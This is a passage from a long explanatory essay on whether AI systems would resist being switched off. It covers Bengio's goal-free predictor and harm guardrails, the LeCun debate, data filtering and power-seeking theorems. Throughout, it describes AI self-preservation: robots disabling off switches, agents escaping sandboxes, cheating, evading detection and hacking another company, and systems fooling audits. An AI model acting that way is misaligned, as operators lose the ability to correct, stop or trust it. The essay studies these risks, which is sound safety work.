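Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can act only by answering questions, and has no goals. They count a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to label pictures as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its designers weighted one label twice as heavily as another.

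The Scientist AI takes a question, some context and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. Someone could ask it whether the coffee will arrive if Russell's robot disables its off switch. It should return a probability of 1, because disabling the switch always works in the example. It makes the same prediction as the robot but has no goal of getting the coffee delivered.

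Bengio thinks today's language models pick up human drives, including the wish to survive, because they learn to imitate human writing. He would therefore label only verified material, such as proofs and scientific measurements, as fact in the training data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he gives the example of someone who writes that the Earth is flat. The data would record only that a person wrote this, and the Scientist AI would have to estimate separately whether it is true. It would then look for the best explanation of everything it had read, which might be that some people form groups around false beliefs.

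As the other safeguard, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where each published prediction affects the odds of the next move. A predictor that wanted the marker at 5 would push it right from both 3 and −3. Their rule treats left and right as mirror images, so a predictor that pushes right at 3 has to push left equally hard at −3, and it can't steer towards 5 from both places. The rule doesn't exclude every aim. As they point out, a predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because it pushes left at 3 and right at −3.

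They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set level even behind a guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If we group randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training target, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

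The result is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but do not measure them. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. At Mila, Bengio compared this with Go. If a random move has a 1% chance of being right and a win takes 100 right moves, the chance of winning by luck is 0.01<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>. But this calculation is valid only if the moves are independent. A predictor that had acquired one general habit, such as understating any harm that might lead people to replace it, would make all its errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a hidden aim could arise inside the network. They reply that the resulting errors would make the predictor fit the target worse, and that nothing in the training would favour the aim because of those errors' effects on the world.

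Nobody has yet built a system that meets all the conditions. The 2026 paper states what labelling the text must achieve but doesn't give a finished method for doing it, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an early version would probably not meet the mathematical conditions.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

A short program is enough to give the Scientist AI a goal. Suppose the program queries the AI for the probability that the coffee will arrive if the robot carries on, and gets 0.9. It then queries the probability if the robot first disables its off switch, and gets 1. The program subtracts 0.02 for the effort, compares 0.98 with 0.9, and instructs the robot to disable the switch. The AI's estimates were both honest, yet the combined system behaves like Russell's robot.

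Bengio and colleagues conceded in their 2025 paper that a user could keep asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carry out the answers, perhaps without meaning to create an agent. They proposed a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm before each action and blocks the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would first forecast the patch's likely consequences. In the coffee example, the guardrail would check whether the operator could still switch the robot off, and would block the plan to disable the switch.

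This guardrail has an advantage over a penalty for a particular action, because people can describe the harm in ordinary language and the predictor can allow for several meanings. Suppose the forbidden harm is "the robot prevents a shutdown", and the predictor assigns a 40% probability that this includes locking the kitchen door. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the plan to lock the door even though nobody mentioned doors. A low threshold also blocks many harmless plans, so designers would have to decide how much usefulness to give up. They would also have to choose the right harm to ask about, which the 2026 paper calls a very difficult question and leaves to people.

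A clever agent could look for plans that the guardrail misjudges, as in the example of the 10,000 plans. Bengio raised a version of this problem in 2019 in reply to LeCun, who had suggested that if AI systems became too clever for human-written objectives, equally powerful systems could set the objectives. LeCun compared these systems to the network that judges another network's output in one method for generating images. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a judge that never changes ends up producing only one kind of output.

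In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio now proposes building the agent deliberately and training it together with its guardrail. The same network would answer questions about which action to take and about harm. It would estimate how reliable its answers are and reject a question when its confidence was low. Training would also stop the agent from optimising too hard in areas where the guardrail is unreliable. Bengio wants to control both the agent and the guardrail because, he admits, a guardrail cannot stop an agent that someone else has trained to defeat it.

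Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for an agent built on the predictor. The theorem in the 2026 paper covers only the predictor, and the paper explicitly excludes deliberate misuse and agents built on top of the predictor. So Bengio has a worked-out argument that the predictor won't develop aims of its own, but only a plan for an agent that would inherit its safety. The 2025 paper adds that technical measures would not be enough without laws and international treaties.

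### The exchange of February 2026

At the Mila workshop on February 5, 2026, an audience member asked Bengio whether removing agency would limit what a system can do, since living things became capable by having to act. He answered that the predictor is a building block on which people can build agents, and that they would control the agency, which would no longer emerge unseen from training.

Later that month, Bengio argued at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a personal blog entry, reproduces a post in which LeCun objected, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason. He thinks the danger is that they have no objectives and only imitate the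 people who wrote their training text. He wants systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails they must obey.

Taken literally, LeCun's claim is too strong. A weather model has no goal of its own, but it still helps a farmer decide when to harvest because the farmer supplies the goal. LeCun's own design also separates prediction from goals. Its world model only predicts what an action would do, and people specify the task cost in a separate part. Bengio's planned agent is closer to this design than the two researchers' statements suggest, since it also combines a predictor with stated goals and adds a check for harm.

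Bengio and LeCun differ over what could go wrong inside the predictor. Bengio thinks a predictor can acquire hidden aims from its training, and most of his theory is about preventing this. LeCun's case for safety rests on the guardrails around the world model. If Bengio is right about the danger, those guardrails could fail even if people wrote them correctly, because a world model with its own aims could give them false predictions.

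Bengio and LeCun still disagreed after incidents later in the year. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain such agents), according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Leaky sandboxes explain how the agents got out but not why they tried to. LeCun's February post suggests one reason, that language models copy the people whose writing they learned from, and Bengio partly agrees.

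## The case that a narrow understanding of the world keeps a system harmless

LeCun designed his guardrails for future systems that can plan. His argument about today's language models is simpler. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he argued in a public debate that AI becomes dangerous only if it acts autonomously. He sees no existential threat from language models at present because he thinks they can't plan intelligently. He therefore disputes premise 1, that the system predicts the results of its actions.

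The limit LeCun describes in present systems might disappear as they improve. Other researchers have considered making a system narrow on purpose by keeping chosen parts of the world out of its model.

### Why LeCun thinks language models lack foresight

In April 2026, LeCun told an audience that almost no current AI agent can predict the outcome of its own actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said people think AI systems are smart because they handle language well, but that the systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world. He is firmer in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, where he tells an investor whose fund has a stake in his company that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting consequences.

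LeCun's reason concerns what these models learn to predict. A model can give every possible next word a probability because the dictionary is finite, but nobody can list all the possible next states of a room. His example is a pen balanced on someone's hand. You can predict that it will fall when you let go, but not the exact direction or how every pixel of a video of the fall will look. He says he spent about ten years failing with systems that tried to predict video at that level of detail. He now works on systems that turn their input into an abstract description without the unpredictable details and make predictions only about that description, so they could predict that the pen will fall without predicting which way.

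LeCun thinks planning requires a model like this because he sees reasoning as a kind of search, like a chess program's. He says a language model has nothing to search through and just produces the next piece of text. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but he considers this a very inefficient substitute for search.

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If each eye sends the brain about a million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A person would need 400,000 years to read that text. According to IT之家, LeCun added in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

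The number of bytes a system has taken in is a poor measure of what it knows about being shut down. The sentence "The server shuts down at six" is about 30 bytes, yet a system could watch video of the server for years without learning as much about the shutdown.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is sceptical for a different reason. According to The Decoder, he thinks statistical prediction copies the patterns of language without any real understanding of causes or logic. He often recommends combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to explicit facts. If he is right about statistical prediction, language models would have trouble foreseeing consequences even in environments that consist entirely of text. This limitation would therefore protect operators more broadly than the one LeCun describes.

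### Adam Brown's reply

Adam Brown, a physicist who works on AI at Google DeepMind, debated LeCun. Brown compared the training of language models to evolution, which produced complex life from the simple rule of having more offspring. He thinks another simple rule, reducing errors in predicting the next word, can produce complex abilities at a large enough scale.

As evidence, Brown said that models could solve Math Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. Researchers who looked inside the models had also found pathways for doing mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that adding data and computing power had stopped helping. He also warned of "agentic misalignment", in which AI systems develop their own goals and deceive people.

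Brown's evidence is a better answer to Marcus than to LeCun. Solving a new Olympiad problem takes a long chain of logic, which Marcus thinks these models lack. But LeCun already accepts that language models are good at mathematics and coding, because most of the reasoning in those subjects is manipulating symbols. He could accept all of Brown's examples and still doubt that the same model can predict what happens to a full cup of coffee when the robot carrying it stops suddenly.

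LeCun's concession about coding matters a great deal to an operator because a language-model agent usually works on a computer, where its surroundings are files, commands and messages. Predicting what happens when someone stops a program or cancels a password is closer to coding than to driving. Zhang and colleagues simulated a shutdown of this kind.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. Even if he is right, the agents got into another company's systems even though they couldn't drive a car or load a dishwasher. So language models could predict a shutdown even if they stay bad at predicting the physical world for many years.

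### The missing part

In the Brown lecture, LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous", so he doesn't claim that a lack of foresight makes agents safe in general. An agent with no reason to cause harm may still delete the only copy of a file because it can't predict what a command will do. Poor foresight can make an agent less likely to resist its operator but more likely to cause accidents.

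LeCun is also trying to supply the foresight he says is missing. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models for uses such as factories, robots and healthcare. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and several robotics companies are building other kinds of world models. If LeCun is right, the lack of foresight protects operators only until one of these projects succeeds.

LeCun expects progress to take a while. He said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human intelligence. But a system doesn't need human intelligence to predict that its off switch will stop it.

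Some world models might leave the operator out. One of LeCun's examples is a model for controlling a turbojet engine. If it included only quantities such as temperature and pressure, a planner using it would be in the same position as the chess program. However, AMI wants generic models that can run any physical system. A factory's records show when the staff shut it down, and a model trained to keep whatever is predictable would probably keep any pattern in those shutdowns. Designers who wanted the model to leave them out would have to take deliberate steps to exclude them.

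### Epistemic exclusion

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a hypothetical AI that doesn't model some chosen part of reality, or models it only crudely. Yudkowsky points out that this is a problem because most facts are linked to many others. Suppose you want an AI that is good at predicting everything except what is in your basement. He suspects that many simple designs would lead the AI to build something that isn't technically a model of your basement but does the same job, because this improves its other predictions.

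He gives a similar example of a good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The digits of 333 add up to 9, so it is divisible by 9 and can't be prime. The mathematician would have to ignore this test whenever it saw the number, and it would also have trouble if someone asked it to multiply 3 by 111.

Russell's coffee robot shows why this matters for the off switch. Its model contained no operator, so it expected every errand to succeed and left the switch alone. But the real operator stops one errand in ten, so after 100 errands the robot has delivered about 90 coffees. If it learns from experience, it lowers its estimate of success to 0.9 without learning that there is an operator. If it also knows that the failures happen when the switch cuts its power, it can work out that disabling the switch is worth 0.98, and it disables the switch to prevent what it takes to be an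 electrical fault.

Yudkowsky points out that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough in practice. Disabling the switch takes effort worth 0.02, so if the coffee is worth 1, the robot leaves the switch alone as long as it estimates the chance of an interruption at below 2%. The true chance is 10%, so the robot's estimate could be badly wrong and the operator would still be in control. The estimate has to be lower when the task is more valuable. If the coffee is worth 100, it has to stay below 0.02%.

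The exclusion also has to last. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make such an exclusion "reflectively stable", meaning that the AI wouldn't want to remove it after considering its own design. A robot that expected 100 coffees and delivered 90 has evidence that something is missing from its model. Finding out what is missing could gain it up to 0.08 per errand, so a robot that can study and change itself has a reason to try.

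Designers might add an overseer that checks every calculation and blocks any that would reveal something about the forbidden subject. But each time the overseer blocked one, the AI would learn that the calculation was related to that subject.

### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* applies this kind of exclusion to minds. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie could understand materials and technology extremely well, but it would model minds only in ways its designers had approved. This restriction would cover its programmers, other AIs and, to some extent, itself.

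An AI with a narrow understanding of the world would find it hard to manipulate its programmers, because it couldn't predict in detail how they would react. It would also be less likely to simulate a person so closely that the simulation could suffer. It would have more trouble improving itself, because it would know less about its own thinking.

The penalty designed for the coffee robot didn't cover talking the operator out of using the switch. A limit on modelling minds could fill that gap, because a robot that can't model the operator's mind would be much worse at persuasion. The limit alone wouldn't stop the robot from jamming the switch, because jamming a material object doesn't require modelling a mind. Arbital accepts that designers would still have to solve most of the problem of making an AI open to correction.

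Arbital describes two ways to build a behaviorist genie. In one, the AI detects when a calculation is turning into a model of a mind and switches to an approved model. It would have to do this even for things that people only partly affect, such as traffic or prices. In the other, designers carefully limit the AI's abilities, and people approve each new subject before the AI can model it. Arbital notes that the AI might try to model people in a new setting once per second, which would give the reviewers 86,400 decisions to make every day.

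A commenter at the foot of the page doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of usefulness. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is nearly under control but becomes a problem when it starts thinking about people, because that would suggest a deep fault that would probably cause trouble in another way. This is a good reason not to rely on the restriction alone, but a weaker reason to reject it as a second safeguard, since designers may not know whether they have got the AI's goals right.

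### Systems without models of people

Some AI safety researchers have proposed more work on capable systems that don't model people at all. One of their main arguments is about audits. Suppose an AI designs transport systems for a city, and human experts check its designs. Half of the designs are good, and the experts pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, 45 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so 90% of the designs that pass are good.

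Suppose another AI understands the experts well enough to make any design look good to them. All 100 designs pass the audit, but only 50 are good, so the city can't use the results to tell the good designs from the bad ones.

The same argument applies to testing an AI for Bostrom's treacherous turn. An AI with no model of the testers, even an indirect one, has no basis for behaving better while they are watching. Its good behaviour would therefore be stronger evidence than the same behaviour from an AI that understands people.

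Audits could still fail. If developers keep changing an AI until its designs pass, they may end up with a version that happens to fool the experts. This is less worrying than an AI that looks for ways to fool them every time it designs something.

Leaving people out might also make bugs less harmful. If a programming error reversed the goal of an AI that was meant to make people happy, it would try to make them unhappy. The same error in an AI that solves puzzles would be much less likely to produce a goal that involves people.

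The main drawback is that an AI that knows nothing about people is bad at serving them. A transport system, for example, has to get people to work on time and must not make them walk miles with their shopping. Somebody would have to write every such requirement into the AI's instructions, and Mallah's objection to LeCun, that there are too many caveats to write down, applies here too. The instructions would also teach the AI about people, since even a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever wrote it.

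An AI without models of people would be most useful for tasks such as proving theorems or designing materials, where the goal can be stated without describing people. Its developers would have to compete with companies that didn't accept this limit. They would probably need an agreement with those companies, or a large enough lead to give up some performance.

### Filtering the training data

A language model trained on human writing will learn about people, but developers can delete text about a narrower subject before training so that the model doesn't learn it. This is called data filtering. Most experiments with it so far aim to stop people from misusing AI, but they are the closest practical test of whether a system can stay ignorant of one subject while learning about everything else.

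In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. Their stricter filter deleted documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training documents and 9% of those for the final stage. Models trained on the remaining text did no better than chance on one kind of test about the removed subject. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

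The ignorance was also hard to reverse. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models still substantially resisted retraining after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The researchers acknowledge that this amount of retraining is small in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could continue longer, though good training material might be hard to get.

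In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. An unfiltered model could match its poor performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were filtered. The effect grew with model size, and the main drawback was slightly worse performance in biology.

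The filtered models still wrote about medicine, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. They could also recognise medical text almost as well as unfiltered models, which made it easier to train some of them to refuse medical questions. That ability helps against misuse, but it is a drawback if the aim is to stop an agent from noticing what it doesn't know. Like the robot that delivered only 90 coffees, such an agent might be able to locate the gap in its knowledge.

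Anthropic had a more modest result when it removed text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Other abilities didn't drop significantly. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, as you would expect if facts are linked as Yudkowsky describes.

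Filters also miss some unwanted text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in them. They warn that a large enough model might learn a forbidden subject from a few examples that slip through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that copes better with missed examples. It steers the unwanted knowledge into particular parts of the network during training, so that developers can delete those parts afterwards. *DETER* (2026) tests whether developers can use the unwanted text to make the subject harder for the model to learn later.

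A bigger problem is that an agent can read the missing information while it works. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about the removed subject. A safeguard added after training prevented this, but none of their models withstood retraining combined with such passages. The research assistant that Zhang and colleagues tested learned from a message it read while working that a shutdown would erase it, and no filter on its training data could have removed that message.

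Knowledge of the off switch would also be unusually hard to filter out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The fact that people can stop a running program comes up throughout writing about computers, so a model trained without any mention of this would probably be of little use for coding.

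Developers could instead remove text about AI systems that misbehave. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could scheme or deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment with a related filter, which removed discussion of AI from the training data. On questions based on textbooks, the share of misaligned answers fell from 40% to 22%.

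Adding text worked much better. When the researchers added invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the training text, misaligned answers to another set of questions fell from 45% to 9%. That model was trained on more text about AI than the model with unfiltered data, so the improvement can't have come from having less information. It fits better with the view that designers can influence a system's aims, even when the system has information about its operator.

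## Whether most goals favour staying switched on

If designers can influence a system's aims, the operator's safety depends partly on how many possible aims favour staying on. Bostrom thinks that many do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for idealised agents. They wanted to test whether people expect machines to seek power only because they imagine machines as human, a suspicion the paper traces to LeCun and Zador, among others.

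### States, rewards and power

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the same kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot. The model has a finite number of possible situations, called states. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects for each step it spends there. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

The agent discounts later rewards. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward *t* steps from now counts for γ<sup>*t*</sup> of its value. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. The optimal policy has the highest discounted total.

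By "power" they mean the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure the power of a state, they draw reward functions at random, find the best total the agent could achieve from that state under each one, and take the average. They leave out the reward for the state the agent is already in, because it can't change that, and they scale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

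power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total − reward for that state)

Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off can only stay off, so its power, the average reward it can collect, is 1/2. A robot that can choose which of two states to stay in takes the higher reward, so its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

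### Ten end states

Suppose a robot has ten possible states. It can be off or in one of nine rooms, and it can move between the rooms but can't leave "off". It discounts future rewards so little (γ is so close to 1) that only the state it settles in matters. If we draw the ten rewards independently from one distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so "off" is best one time in ten. The other nine times in ten, the optimal policy is to avoid being off, which includes stopping the operator from using the switch if the robot can do so without losing any reward.

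The theorem doesn't depend on independent draws. If we assign any ten different rewards to the ten states in every possible order, the highest reward lands on "off" in 362,880 of the 3,628,800 orders, which is again one in ten. This holds even if we start from a reward function that designers wrote to give "off" the highest reward.

The proof relies on the fact that if a reward function makes "off" better than the kitchen, swapping those two rewards makes the kitchen better than "off". So "off" can't be better than the kitchen in more than half of the shuffled versions, and it is the best option in a smaller share of them when there are other rooms too. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the shuffled versions.

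The kitchen is also best only one time in ten, so the robot usually won't stay there either. But it can pass through the kitchen on its way somewhere else, whereas it can't leave "off", so it has to avoid being shut down to end up anywhere else. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost that catches the player ends the game. Staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open, so most reward functions favour it, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

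Whether the robot prefers to stay on also depends on its patience. Suppose being off is worth 0.6 a step and the best room is worth 0.9, but the robot must first spend a step in a corridor worth 0. It then compares 0.6 with 0.9γ, so it accepts shutdown if γ is below 2/3. A myopic agent, which cares only about the immediate result of its next action, would compare being off with being in the corridor. If rewards were random, it would prefer each half the time.

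Foresight also matters. If the robot doesn't know which action leads to which room, it will end up in a random one. It then expects the average of the nine rooms' rewards, which is better than the reward for being off under only half of all reward functions. Staying on is better under three-quarters of them if the robot knows how to reach three of the rooms, and under nine-tenths if it can reach all nine. Turner and colleagues describe a similar agent with five end states, two of which are very hard to find. With evenly spread rewards, its power rises from 1/2 when it acts at random to 3/4 when it can reach three of them and 5/6 when it can reach all five. In this model, poor understanding gives the operator some protection, which shrinks as the agent learns.

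Turner and colleagues point out that the theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that it doesn't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also note that designers don't pick reward functions at random.

### Help, pursuit and catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

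- Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
- Many agents would probably pursue power.
- Many agents would probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Competing goals can outweigh the benefit of gaining money or power, just as they can outweigh the benefit of avoiding shutdown. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Most people want some money, but very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

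Whether an agent seeks power also depends on what it must give up to get it. Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. In the example of the ten states, if resisting the operator permanently lowers the value of every room by 0.4, the share of reward functions that favour resisting falls from 90% to about 50%.

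Even when there is no penalty for gaining power, the option that gives an agent more power isn't always the one most goals favour. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route leads to three end states and another leads to only two of them. The first route gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because an agent that wants either of the two shared states reaches it sooner by the other route.

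Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about shutdown, not the disempowerment of humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they don't prove it. Thorstad replies that "power" in their sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power. An agent that likes to keep its options open also wouldn't necessarily want to get rid of people. Gallow points out that other agents tend to force an agent to make more decisions, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices.

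This is a good objection to the claim about catastrophe, but it doesn't affect the claim that a system would resist its operator. A coffee robot that locks the kitchen door to finish an errand is resisting its operator, even if it doesn't seek power over anyone else.

### Dreamland

For his second challenge, Thorstad replaces "off" with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between any of these states but can never leave, and all it can do there is something like counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states and there are still nine rooms. If we shuffle the rewards, the best state is in Dreamland 100 times in 109, or about 92% of the time. Most agents would then go to Dreamland and stay there, by the same reasoning that made most agents avoid "off".

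Thorstad thinks neither available reply helps the theorem's defenders. If they accept the result, giving agents a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If they say that an intelligent agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would value all these states about equally, they can no longer treat every shuffle as equally relevant.

A defender could answer that an agent which values all of Dreamland equally needs only one reward for it. Dreamland would then be best one time in ten, just as "off" was, and most agents would still avoid it. But the agent might care just as little about which room it is in. The result depends on which differences matter to it:

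| What the agent distinguishes | How often the harmless option is best |
|---|---|
| Nine rooms and "off" | 1 in 10 |
| Nine rooms and 100 states in Dreamland | 100 in 109 |
| Nine rooms and Dreamland as a whole | 1 in 10 |
| The rooms as a whole and Dreamland as a whole | 1 in 2 |

We can't tell how many goals favour staying switched on without knowing something about which differences between outcomes matter under those goals. An agent that cares about coffee, for example, can usually affect the differences that matter to it only while it is running.

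Dreamland would also be a poor substitute for an off switch. If Dreamland were always open, most of these agents would go straight there and never fetch coffee. If it opened only when the operator pressed the button, they would have a reason to get the operator to press it, perhaps by misbehaving. An agent that did either would fail Thornley's requirements.

### What shuffled rewards tell us about training

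Thorstad's third challenge is that, even if we knew how to count goals, an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He describes an agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most shuffled versions of its values favour staying on, but the agent prefers to be off. The shuffled versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

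Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the ways to shuffle these values among the four acts would favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He argues that a superintelligent agent with reasonably good training would likewise not end up with terrible values just because many terrible values are possible.

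Turner, the theorem's lead author, has come to a similar view. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers of them. He quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. The network gets new sums right, even though almost all the functions that fit its training examples give wrong answers to most other sums. Counting functions would wrongly predict that it fails, because training strongly favours some functions over others. Turner adds that the "reward" in training mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network, so training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily give it the goal of getting them.

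His essay is mainly about whether language models will start to scheme without being trained to pursue goals. He excludes systems deliberately trained as autonomous agents, and in a reply to a commenter he agrees that long training of this kind could be a very bad idea. His argument is therefore more reassuring about systems that only predict text than about systems trained to complete long tasks.

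Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, tried to bring the theorem closer to real systems by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. Their result requires only that the agent be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as its goal, redirects its choices. Suppose the robot looks at only three of the ten end states, picked at random, and goes to the best of those. It will often miss the best one overall, but if we shuffle the rewards it still ends up off only one time in ten. This answers the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's objection, because the result still doesn't show which goal training will produce.

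Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered which goals fit the training data. Suppose the robot was never switched off during training and never visited the attic. Two goals that differ only in how they value "off" and the attic would then have earned the same rewards, so both fit the training data equally well. Krakovna and Kramar argue that such a robot is likely to avoid shutdown when it first faces it. In their model, the robot collects the reward for "off" only once but can collect the reward for another state repeatedly. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the attic is worth 1 a step, staying there for ever is worth 10, so the robot would choose the attic over a single reward of 5 for shutting down.

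This is a good reason for developers to include shutdown in the training. But if they do, swapping the values of "off" and the attic does change the training rewards, so the argument no longer applies in the same way. The addition example is also a problem for Krakovna and Kramar, because it shows that training can strongly favour a few of the many possibilities that fit the data.

Training could also favour dangerous goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system with ambitious goals that people wouldn't want. The system predicts that its supervisors would penalise bad behaviour, so it behaves well and earns high rewards, which strengthen the unwanted goals that led it to behave well. But the argument starts with a system that already has such goals, so it doesn't show how likely they are to arise.

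*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes power-seeking as proven or measured wherever that is currently possible, which covers optimal policies, learned goals under certain assumptions, and small simulated worlds. Thorstad could accept all of those results and still doubt that they apply to the systems people will deploy.

### How misaligned a system has to be

Thorstad accepts that training will give some systems slightly wrong goals. A system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it's no threat to humanity. A system would disempower humanity only if it cared far too little about the harm of doing so or valued something else enough to outweigh that harm.

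Thorstad thinks the usual examples of wrong goals don't show that training will produce extreme ones, partly because many come from very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would do this. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

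This makes a system less likely to do harm by taking an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence about the system's goals, because a system can predict what people would object to without having a goal of avoiding it. GPT-4o's answers about what it would do also aren't evidence of how it would act if it had the tools to do it.

A system doesn't need to be extremely misaligned to resist its operator. Russell's coffee robot would do so if it counted defiance as a loss of 0.07 instead of 0.09. An error that small might never lead to a catastrophe, but the operator would still be unable to switch the robot off.

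### Gallow's three biases

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proves that if Sia makes only one choice, between any two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either. So if she had to choose between being off and being put in one particular room, she would be equally likely to prefer either. Few goals favour "off" in the example with ten end states because a robot that stays on can choose among nine rooms later.

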